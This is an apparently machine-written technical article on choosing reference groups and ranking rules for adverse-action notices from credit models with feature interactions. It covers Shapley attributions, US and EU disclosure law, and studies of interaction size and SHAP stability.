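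Other groups differed more. The number and mix of accounts carried some information about default on their own, but very little once the rest of the record was known. The two estimation methods agreed well on delinquency and revolving credit (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87) but poorly on installment debt (0.35). Nobody knows the true risk in this dataset, so agreement between the methods can't prove that either is accurate. The approved band held only 45 to 76 people, and the researchers drew 30 of them for each applicant. A lender with so few approved applicants would have little room to select similar references.

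### Choosing a comparison for a given use

Independent draws are the best default for a model validator who wants to know what the model would do, including with unusual applicants. The validator can group related fields and check whether the mixed records look plausible. Tree-path values can serve as a quick screen, and comparing them with independent draws on a few hundred applicants would show whether using them changes which features rank highest. Conditional draws or conditional evidence fit research on borrowers better, because the researcher also wants to learn about the correlations.

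Explaining a denial requires a reference group of approved applicants, and data can only narrow the choice of group. The lender can explain the same declined applicants against every group it could defend and count how often the leading reason changes. The choice hardly matters where the reason stays the same. Where it changes, the lender has to make a policy decision about whether to compare someone with a serious delinquency to approved applicants in general or to approved applicants who also paid late. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one comparison group. Choosing the group before seeing the reasons would at least prevent a lender from picking the one that produces the most convenient reasons.

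Asking users which version they prefer may not help much either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of filling in absent features, though not the tree-path method, on credit, fraud and other data. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, none of the eight reliably improved decision accuracy over showing no explanation. Conditional draws, a baseline of average values and a method based on hypothetical changes to the case raised the odds of greater confidence by about 50 to 60 percent. Participants found explanations clearest when each absent value came from a separate random record. That method ignores every correlation between features, so it can easily create records that could not exist.

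## Whether a denial notice should divide a joint effect

After a lender picks a reference and computes every feature's share, it still has to choose a few reasons to list on the denial notice. Suppose two features raised the score only in combination. The lender could split the joint effect between them and rank each half against the other features' shares. It could rank features by how far correcting each one alone would lower the score. Or it could name the combination as a reason. These rules can produce different notices for the same applicant, model and reference.

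### What US law asks for

The duty to give reasons dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

Regulation B requires the principal reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary limits the reasons to factors the lender actually considered or scored, but doesn't require the notice to explain how or why a factor counted. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But it must include each principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

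Lenders may use different methods to select the reasons, and the commentary gives two examples. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score on that factor, either among applicants who barely passed or among all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Any method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

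Both examples assume a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor separately. In a boosted model with interactions, utilization has no separate point value, because its effect depends on file age and perhaps on other features. In a model without interactions, a feature's shortfall in points, its SHAP value and the fall in score after correcting that feature alone are the same number, if all three use the same comparison group. The commentary's examples therefore fit every rule, and give little help in choosing among the rules when interactions make them disagree.

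The commentary comes closest to addressing combinations in its advice on automatic denials. A lender that automatically declines applicants because of one or more negative factors, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose the specific factor. Suppose a lender declines anyone with both a file under two years old and utilization above 50 percent. A notice that mentioned only one of these conditions would not adequately describe the policy. A leaf in a boosted tree applies the same kind of test, except that it adds to a score instead of deciding the case alone. By analogy, a lender should be free to name a combination, but the commentary does not require it.

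A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender turns someone down partly because of a credit report and has used a credit score. The lender must then disclose up to four key factors that hurt the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Lenders must list these factors in order of importance, "based on their effect on the credit score" (the Act's definition, quoted in CFPB, 2024, a circular since withdrawn). That phrase is ambiguous when features interact. If utilization adds 4 points only in combination with a short file, its effect is 4 points by one measure and 2 by another.

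### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on credit denials by complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender's duty to give reasons is the same however complex its algorithm is. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm led to a denial because of the applicant's profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. The 2023 circular also argued that naming the exact factor matters more when its link to credit risk is not obvious, since the lender doesn't have to explain the link. It did not discuss factors that act jointly.

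The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. It said in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) that it would now issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and consumers' lawyers can still use the interpretations in court.

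The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars were not binding and the statute and regulation they interpreted remain in force. For instance, the rule against checking the closest available reason is in Appendix C of Regulation B itself.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but did not change the section on notices. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could count as discrimination because of its results, and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special lending programs. Under the revised commentary, lenders should still send the usual notice to people who don't qualify for such a program. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

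Other federal regulators have not settled how to explain an interaction either. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, named after the agency's new term for the technology. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

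Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the OCC's AI guidance ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Lenders must already give reasons, so a guarantee would help most if it also specified what the explanation must contain.

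Federal Reserve officials have focused on questions other than how a lender should explain joint effects. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulator, thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies. In November the Fed raised a concern about the data models use, warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

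### A notice that omits the largest corrections

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, dividing a joint effect changes the notice. An applicant has a short credit history, high utilization, a delinquency and several inquiries. The short history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds score, but only when they occur together. The delinquency adds 3 by itself and the inquiries add 2.5.

Baseline Shapley, which the Wells Fargo procedure uses, gives 2 each to the interacting features, short history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries instead. But correcting either the short history or the utilization would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed problem. If a credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilization, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

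The notice is still accurate by at least one reasonable test. Take some of the applicant's factors, replace them with the reference's values, and record how far the score falls. Do this for every possible group of factors except the empty group and the full set. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when the replaced group contains more of the factors that it names. Shanklin and colleagues measure this with a correlation that weights each group D, out of m factors, by

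$$\kappa(D) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

With four factors, each group of one or three gets twice the weight of each group of two. The researchers prove that, among notices of the same length, the one with the largest Baseline Shapley shares always has the highest correlation. For their example, the correlations work out as follows:

| Reasons on the notice | Average share | Correlation | Average fall from correcting one reason alone |
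|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Delinquency and one interacting feature | 2.5 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Both interacting features | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The last column ranks the same three notices in the opposite order. Each ranking describes something true about the model, so requiring notices to be faithful to the model doesn't settle which ranking to use. Shanklin and colleagues therefore consider the purpose of denial notices.

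One purpose of a denial notice is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to act on a forbidden reason if they have to state their reasons. Another is to help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes, which favors naming the factors whose correction would help most. But dividing a joint effect avoids crediting all of it to several factors at once. The law doesn't settle which consideration should prevail, since a notice lists reasons but not how much each one contributed.

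The researchers don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by single corrections, and they give the counterexample of a penalty that applies when *either* of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, as in the earlier model of this kind. A lender that ranked factors this way would attribute the penalty to neither and could omit it from the notice.

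Shanklin and colleagues are more definite about the reference, favoring one close to the approval cutoff because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. As the previous section showed, the choice of reference can change the ranking even before a lender decides how to handle interactions.

### Three rules compared

We can compare the two cases by giving them the same total gap. Suppose the approved reference scores −5 and the lender declines anyone who scores above −1.50. In both cases, the applicant's four problems add 9.5 to the reference score, giving 4.5, so the score would have to fall by at least 6 for approval. These scores are extreme, but using them keeps the example's original numbers.

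| Rule for a two-reason notice | Both problems needed: reasons named | Score after correcting them | Either problem enough: reasons named | Score after correcting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | Delinquency; inquiries | −1.0 | Delinquency; inquiries | −1.0 |
| Largest single correction | Short history; utilization | 0.5 | Delinquency; inquiries | −1.0 |
| Name the combination | Short history with utilization; delinquency | −2.5 | Short history with utilization; delinquency | −2.5 |

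In this example, only the notices that name the combination would lead to an approval. A different cutoff could change that, and naming the combination puts three features on a notice with two reasons. Still, the table shows what each rule leaves out.

Ranking by share disadvantages joint effects. The pair adds more to the score than any other item, but appears on neither notice in the first row. If two features have no other effects, their joint effect must be more than twice as large as a third feature's own effect for either of them to outrank it. A joint effect of three features must be more than three times as large. A lender that uses this rule should be able to explain why a problem matters less for the notice when the model needs more columns to detect it.

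Ranking by single corrections is better for finding one wrong entry in a credit file. If the utilization figure is wrong, the applicant in the first case sees utilization on the notice. But this rule uses both lines for the same 4 points, and an applicant who corrects both problems gains no more than by correcting one. The four single corrections add up to 13.5, while the gap is 9.5. In the second case they add up to 5.5, because the rule leaves out the penalty.

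Naming the combination avoids both errors, but the lender first has to decide which features count as a combination. Delinquency and inquiries together add 5.5 points, more than the interacting pair does. If any two features could form a reason, delinquency and inquiries would come first, even though they do not interact in the model. By the same logic, the applicant's entire record would be the largest reason. The rule therefore needs a minimum interaction, below which features are listed separately.

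The lender also has to decide how to rank a combination. Ranking by the interaction alone works when both problems are needed, because the interaction is +4. When either problem is enough, the interaction is −4, as in the earlier model, so the pair would drop to the bottom of the list. Ranking the pair by the fall in score when both features change gives 4 in each case. This treats the two features as one group, with the risk of very large groups mentioned earlier.

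"Short credit history with high utilization" would fairly describe either case, but the applicant needs to correct only one problem in the first and both in the second. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain the difference, but a lender that wants to help could write "high utilization for someone with a short credit history" in the first case. In the second, it could list the problems separately and note that either one raises the risk.

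A longer notice would remove much of the disagreement. If the notice had four lines, the first applicant would see all four problems under either the share rule or the single-correction rule. But real applicants often have more than four adverse factors, so lenders can't always avoid choosing a rule.

A sensible compromise is to start with the largest shares and then test the result. If an omitted feature or interacting pair would lower the score more than one of the listed reasons does, the lender should add it or be able to justify leaving it out. This test would catch the omission in both examples and give the lender a better answer to an applicant who claimed that the notice had left out a principal reason. It needs little extra computing if the lender already calculates Baseline Shapley exactly for a few groups of features, because that calculation includes the scores for every single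 and paired correction.

### Counterfactual explanations

Correcting one feature at a time is a simple form of counterfactual explanation, which describes how an application would have had to differ for the lender to approve it. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Most methods search for a small change that reverses the decision, and they can change several features at once.

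Counterfactual explanations can handle both examples. When the penalty requires both the short history and the utilization, the applicant can get below the cutoff by correcting one of them and either the delinquency or the inquiries, which lowers the score by 7 or 6.5. When either one is enough for the penalty, the applicant has to correct both, along with either the delinquency or the inquiries. A counterfactual explanation therefore shows how much the applicant must change, without requiring the lender to define or measure an interaction.

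It also leaves things out. In the first example, four different pairs of corrections lead to approval:

- short history and delinquency
- short history and inquiries
- utilization and delinquency
- utilization and inquiries

A lender that sent only the third would not mention the short history or the inquiries, which could conflict with the rule against excluding a principal reason. Sending all four would solve this problem, but the list would grow quickly with more features.

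Choosing the "smallest" change is also difficult because a year of credit history and $5,000 of card debt have no natural common scale. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that statistics from the training data can't supply one. They also note that the model may change before the person applies again, and that a change in a feature may not correspond to anything a person can do. For example, an applicant can lengthen a genuine credit history only by waiting. An applicant who pays down a card might also reasonably take the explanation as a promise of approval, which few lenders would want to make.

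A counterfactual therefore works better alongside the principal reasons than in place of them. A lender could list the reasons and then give one realistic change that would have led to approval, clearly labeled as an example.

There is little evidence on what applicants would understand. Neither the trial with 37 case reviewers nor the study of fever and cough, both described earlier, showed people a notice about their own application. A lender could learn more by giving people different versions of a notice, asking which single change would help the applicant most, and checking their answers against the model.

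### Disclosing the data in Colorado

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and provide a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has also adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

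Showing the data would help the applicant whose utilization was wrong, even if the notice named only delinquency and inquiries, so the choice of ranking would matter less for finding errors. It would help someone whose data are correct much less, because a list of fifty entries doesn't show which ones mattered or which mattered only in combination.

### European law

Three European laws give people a right to an explanation of some automated credit decisions. None expressly requires a lender to disclose interactions, but they require more than a list of factors.

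The General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" for certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is enough.

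The main difference from Regulation B is the word "how", since Regulation B lets a lender omit how it used the information. If a model penalizes high utilization only when the credit file is short, a list that ranks the two features separately arguably doesn't explain how the model used either one. But the judgment does not require a company to measure joint effects. It suggests that a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. If the company varied only one item at a time, that explanation would reveal a penalty that requires both problems but miss one that either problem alone can trigger.

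The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also express a view and request a review by a person. The directive doesn't specify a method of explanation or mention combinations of features. The review may be the most practical protection, because an employee who can rerun the model can test the changes an applicant asks about.

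The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. A combination of features that added more to the score than anything else could reasonably count as a main element. Article 86 doesn't define "main elements", though, so a lender that divided the combination's effect between two features could argue that it had disclosed both features.

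## How large and how stable interactions are in credit models

Reporting combinations of features creates extra work for the lender and a longer explanation for the applicant. It is worthwhile only if interactions noticeably change credit scores and the lender can measure them reliably. Most evidence on their size comes from comparing models trained on the same data with and without interactions.

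### Accuracy with and without interactions

Gao and Sun (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Interaction Scores* on two public datasets: the FICO home equity data (HELOC), with 10,459 applications, and the Taiwanese credit card data, with 30,000 clients. Each dataset has 23 features, which form 253 pairs. They scored the models by log loss, which penalizes low predicted probabilities for the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues varied XGBoost's tree depth on 18 features of the Taiwanese data and on a simulated set of card applications. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which higher is better.

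| Data | Measure | No interactions | With pairs | Larger interactions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, Gao and Sun | Log loss | 0.5508 | 0.5508 (2 pairs) | 0.5633 |
| Taiwan, Gao and Sun | Log loss | 0.4312 | 0.4303 (5 pairs) | 0.4325 |
| Taiwan, Yang and colleagues | AUC | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.776 |
| Simulated applications, Yang and colleagues | AUC | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.754 |

On the real credit data, interactions improved the models' scores very little, and the least restricted model was sometimes the worst. The gain of 0.004 in AUC on the Taiwanese data is smaller than the standard deviation of each model's score across ten random splits, which was 0.006 to 0.007. The same kind of test easily detects strong interactions in other data. When Yang and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals, allowing pairwise interactions cut the typical error from 0.662 to 0.413 on a log scale.

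Sample size may explain part of the result. Gao and Sun split the data into several parts, so each HELOC model was trained on only about 2,800 applications and each Taiwanese one on about 8,000 clients. They also tested French motor insurance data with different numbers of records. Ordinary XGBoost had a higher error than the model without interactions when each model was trained on 20,000 policies (0.3173 against 0.3159), but a lower error with about 180,000 (0.3055 against 0.3128). A lender with millions of accounts might therefore gain more from interactions than the public credit datasets suggest.

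Other work on HELOC is less favorable to simple models. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) found in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* that a neural network classified 74.75 percent of cases correctly and beat an additive model that had won an award in FICO's competition. One or two simple rules classified 70 to 72 percent correctly. Data preparation can matter as much as the type of model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that XGBoost's AUC on the same data was 0.782 with the original features and 0.800 with yes-or-no versions of them, although both figures varied considerably between test samples.

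### The Lending Club study

In their 2025 study, Schwartz and colleagues used loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018, much as a lender applies a model to later applicants. About 20 percent of the borrowers defaulted. With all 87 features, the AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for an explainable boosting machine, which includes no interactions among more than two features. The researchers did not tune these models extensively, so a carefully tuned XGBoost might have done better.

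They then ranked the features by SHAP value and trained models on only the highest-ranked ones. Adding features beyond the first ten barely improved scores. With so few features, the explainable boosting machine still performed about as well as XGBoost, while penalized logistic tree regression did worse than both.

They trained more versions of the explainable boosting machine, with zero to nine interaction pairs, to measure the value of interactions. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of defaults the model catches with the share of its warnings that prove correct. The largest improvement was 0.4 percent, with all nine pairs. They concluded that lenders can sometimes leave out interactions and still beat logistic regression.

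This is good evidence that a small model without interactions can rank Lending Club borrowers about as well as a large one, but weaker evidence that interactions are unimportant for every borrower. The study chose features by their average importance, so it could have excluded a feature that matters only in combination with others, and only for a few borrowers, before the test. The largest version also included only nine of the 45 possible pairs among the ten features.

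The data may also understate interactions because they include summary credit scores, which already condense much of the credit file, possibly including some of its interactions. The borrower's FICO score was one of the two most important features in all three full models, and HELOC contains a similar score. A lender that builds a model from raw bureau records might find more interactions.

### Small average gains and large individual effects

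Suppose that a model without interactions gives an applicant a default probability of q, but the true probability is p. The error raises that applicant's expected log loss by

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If a model predicts a 20 percent chance of default and the true probability is 40 percent, the expected log loss for that applicant rises by 0.105. If the model makes this error for one applicant in a hundred and is right about everyone else, the average log loss rises by only 0.001. That is about the size of the improvement Gao and Sun got by adding five feature pairs to the Taiwanese model. A lender with a 25 percent cutoff would approve all of the misjudged applicants under this model but decline them under one that predicted the correct 40 percent.

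The same average gain could come from an error of about 0.1 in everyone's log-odds, which would change few decisions. A test score alone can't distinguish these cases.

In the French insurance data, adding 12 feature pairs, the average number that passed Gao and Sun's test, reduced the error by about 1 percent. One of those pairs, the age and brand of the car, typically had an effect of 0.15 on the logarithm of the claim rate, but the effect was 0.85 for new cars of one brand. The predicted claim rate for those cars was 2.3 times what the separate effects of age and brand implied. In a second model, trained on different policies, the effect was 0.70, or twice the rate implied by the separate effects. The raw records showed the same pattern. These cars had 0.45 claims per year of insurance, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands.

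There is little evidence of this kind for credit. Interactions were large for the German Credit applicant described earlier, but that was one person. Sudjianto and Burakov built a strong interaction into their simulated bureau. None of the accuracy comparisons above gives the number of applicants who would get a different decision if the lender removed interactions from the model.

A lender can count the applicants whose decisions change by scoring the same applicants with the unrestricted model and the model with restricted interactions, then checking who crosses the cutoff. Retraining alone also changes some scores, so the lender should make the same comparison between two copies of the unrestricted model trained with different random seeds. Only the number of changed decisions above that baseline is evidence of interactions.

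### Whether the same pairs reappear

A model fitted to a limited number of defaults will contain some interactions that are only noise. Gao and Sun test for this by training two models on separate records. For each pair of features, they purify the first model's table of two-way partial dependence, leaving only the interaction. They keep the pair if the second model reproduces enough of that interaction. By default, the reproduced part must be at least a quarter of the interaction's original strength and at least 2 percent of the standard deviation of the model's predictions.

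Changing the second threshold shows how strong the repeatable interactions are. The table gives the number of pairs that passed, averaged across five splits of each dataset.

| Minimum strength, as a share of the predictions' standard deviation | HELOC | Taiwan | French motor insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| 3% | 0.2 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 0 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
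| 10% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

HELOC and the Taiwanese data each have 253 candidate pairs, and the insurance data has only 36, yet far more of the insurance pairs are strong. When no minimum strength was required, 23 HELOC pairs passed, but adding them to the model raised its log loss from 0.5508 to 0.5541. These strengths are averages over each dataset, so a pair that is weak on average could still matter for a few applicants.

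The lists of credit pairs also changed greatly from split to split. Gao and Sun measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of pairs they share by the number that appear in either, so identical lists would score 1. The average was 0.05 for HELOC and 0.21 for Taiwan. Only one pair, the latest repayment status and the latest bill, passed in all five Taiwanese splits.

A rough calculation shows why small datasets give such unstable results. If 1 percent of the 2,800 HELOC applications in a training sample combine a young file with high utilization, the model has 28 examples of that combination to learn from. About half of the applicants in HELOC default, so the standard error of the group's log-odds is about 1/√(28 × 0.25) = 0.38. An interaction of 0.6, as in the small tree, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Where defaults are rarer, a lender needs more applicants for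 the same precision.

Different algorithms can also find very different numbers of interactions with similar accuracy. On the Taiwanese data, Yang and colleagues' depth-two XGBoost model contained an average of 93 interacting pairs and their explainable boosting machine 49, and both had an AUC of 0.774. GAMI-Net, the neural-network model, used about one pair and had an AUC of 0.770. Whether a lender tells an applicant about a particular combination of features may therefore depend on which algorithm its developers chose.

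Some interactions recur across models. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, three algorithms fitted to home mortgage data all ranked the interaction between FICO score and loan-to-value ratio highly. Only one found an interaction between FICO score and the unemployment rate, which it ranked among its top four. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) fitted XGBoost to mortgage defaults and found the strongest interactions among FICO score, loan-to-value ratio and delinquency status. Lenders can trust an interaction more when several methods find it than when it appears in a single model.

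These credit studies measured average patterns, not SHAP interaction values for individual applicants. On twelve artificial functions with known interactions and little or no noise, Gao and Sun found that a TreeSHAP ranking placed 87 percent of the true pairs in its top 15, compared with 48 percent for the H-statistic. Loan default records are noisier, so SHAP-based scores may not identify pairs as well in credit data. None of the credit studies retrained a model and checked whether an applicant's SHAP interaction values stayed the same.

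### Stability of ordinary SHAP values

Researchers have tested the stability of SHAP values more often for single features than for interactions. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the Taiwanese data with the same settings but different random seeds. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang ranked the 79 features in each model by the total size of their SHAP values across all clients.

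The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models, and a two-month payment delay in September 2005 ranked second in 93. The August payment amount ranked anywhere from fourth to ninth, which could matter for a notice that lists four reasons. Features in the middle of the list moved much more, and one took 25 different ranks between 15 and 61. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was still 0.9775 out of a possible 1, so it can be high for the whole list even when individual features move a lot.

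Lin and Wang recommend that lenders scrutinize features with unstable ranks more closely before using them in explanations to customers. Their rankings describe the whole population, though, and a single applicant's reasons could be more or less stable.

SHAP rankings can also remain stable as borrowers change. *CredWise* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between a credit model's feature rankings in 2017 and 2018, although the distribution of utilization had shifted noticeably since the training period. Stable rankings don't guarantee stable interaction values. In the earlier model −3 + 4AB, with a population as the reference, suppose the frequency of each problem rises from 10 to 20 percent. For an applicant with both problems, each SHAP value falls only from 1.98 to 1.92, but the interaction falls by about a fifth, from 3.24 to 2.56.

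Correlated features make rankings less stable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on the same non-credit data with different seeds and classed 23 percent of feature pairs as unstable. In the worst case, two features swapped places about half the time. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) gives an explanation specific to boosting. When two features carry similar information, an early tree uses one of them, which makes later trees slightly more likely to use the same one, because each tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it. Like Caraker and colleagues, the paper recommends averaging over several models. This effect could plausibly determine which of two late-payment features appears to interact with utilization, but the paper's evidence concerns rankings of single features.

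Most borrowers repay, and this class imbalance may be another source of instability. Lin and Wang decided against adding artificial defaulters to balance their data because this might make the SHAP values inaccurate, but they did not test it. About 22 percent of their clients defaulted, so the imbalance was fairly mild.

Schwartz and colleagues instead gave defaults extra weight in training. In principle, counting each default four times multiplies everyone's predicted odds by four, which adds 1.39 to every log-odds score. The constant cancels out of interactions in log-odds, but it can reverse the sign of an interaction in probability. In the additive model −3 + 2A + 2B, the shift changes the earlier interaction from +24 to −11 percentage points. A lender that weights its training data should therefore measure interactions in log-odds, or first convert the scores back to realistic probabilities.

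### When a curve looks like an interaction

Correlation also makes it hard to tell an interaction between two features from a curved effect of one of them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two measures of card debt, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of ρ. Then we can write x₂ as ρx₁ plus an independent remainder, e, and the product becomes

$$x_1x_2 = \rho x_1^2 + x_1e$$

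The first term is a curve in x₁ alone. If the features are normally distributed, it accounts for 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the product's variance. An additive model can use curves in both features, which raises the share it can reproduce to 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)².

| Correlation | Share reproduced by the curve in x₁ | Share reproduced by curves in both features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% |

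At a correlation of 0.9, the interaction and the two curves are nearly indistinguishable in the data, and an accuracy test will usually show no benefit from the product. The choice still matters for people whose two values differ. For an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the product is 0 and the curve in x₁ is 0.9. Only about 2 percent of people with x₁ = 1 have a value of x₂ that low, so a lender would have few records for choosing between the two forms.

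Main effects can also be mistaken for interactions. Gao and Sun tested FAST, the method that explainable boosting machines use to screen pairs, on artificial data. In 83 percent of the false pairs it selected, one feature had a main effect, and the pair's term helped fit curvature that the model had not yet captured. Fitting the main effects thoroughly before looking for interactions should reduce this error.

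Checking a second model may not expose false interactions when features are close copies of each other. In another of Gao and Sun's artificial datasets, x₀ and x₁ interacted, and two other features were noisy copies of them, with correlations of 0.9. In 19 of 20 runs with XGBoost, their test kept the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies. The false interactions were about a seventh as strong as the true one, but both models had learned them. In 56 of 60 runs with a neural network, the test kept only the true pair. The false pairs affect the XGBoost model's scores, so a lender has to account for them when it explains a decision.

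### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

The broadest independent tests of explanation tools on credit models come from FinRegLab's work with two Stanford business professors, Blattner and Spiess. Their *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluated open-source tools and tools from seven companies, including H2O.ai, Fiddler and Zest AI, using a representative sample of US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Every company had to explain the same four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a neural network that used hundreds of features. Four companies also supplied their own models.

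Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real applicant's score, so the researchers compared the tools with simple benchmarks. For applicants the model rejected, they checked whether other people with similar values of the features a tool had named were also likely to be rejected. They also changed those features in a favorable direction and measured how far the predicted default probability fell. If the tool is useful, changing the features it named should lower the probability more than changing features picked at random or features closely correlated with the named ones.

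Some tools passed these tests even on the complex models, while others did no better than random choice. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, and no tool was best at every task. FinRegLab's summary, *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), expresses "cautious optimism" about such tools.

The more accurate tools also tended to agree with one another. Most of the remaining disagreements on complex models disappeared once the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might select mortgage payments 30 days late and another might select payments 60 days late, but both would count as mortgage delinquency. This supports grouping features before writing the reasons on a notice.

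The tests rated lists of single features, so a tool could pass without showing that two features on its list raised the score only in combination. The researchers did not assess models interpretable by design. The bureau required them to hide some feature descriptions, so they could not turn the results into the reasons an applicant would read. They warn, with medium confidence, that a short list of the main factors may leave out valuable information about how a model behaves in unusual situations. Scoring an applicant with a rare combination of features is one such situation.
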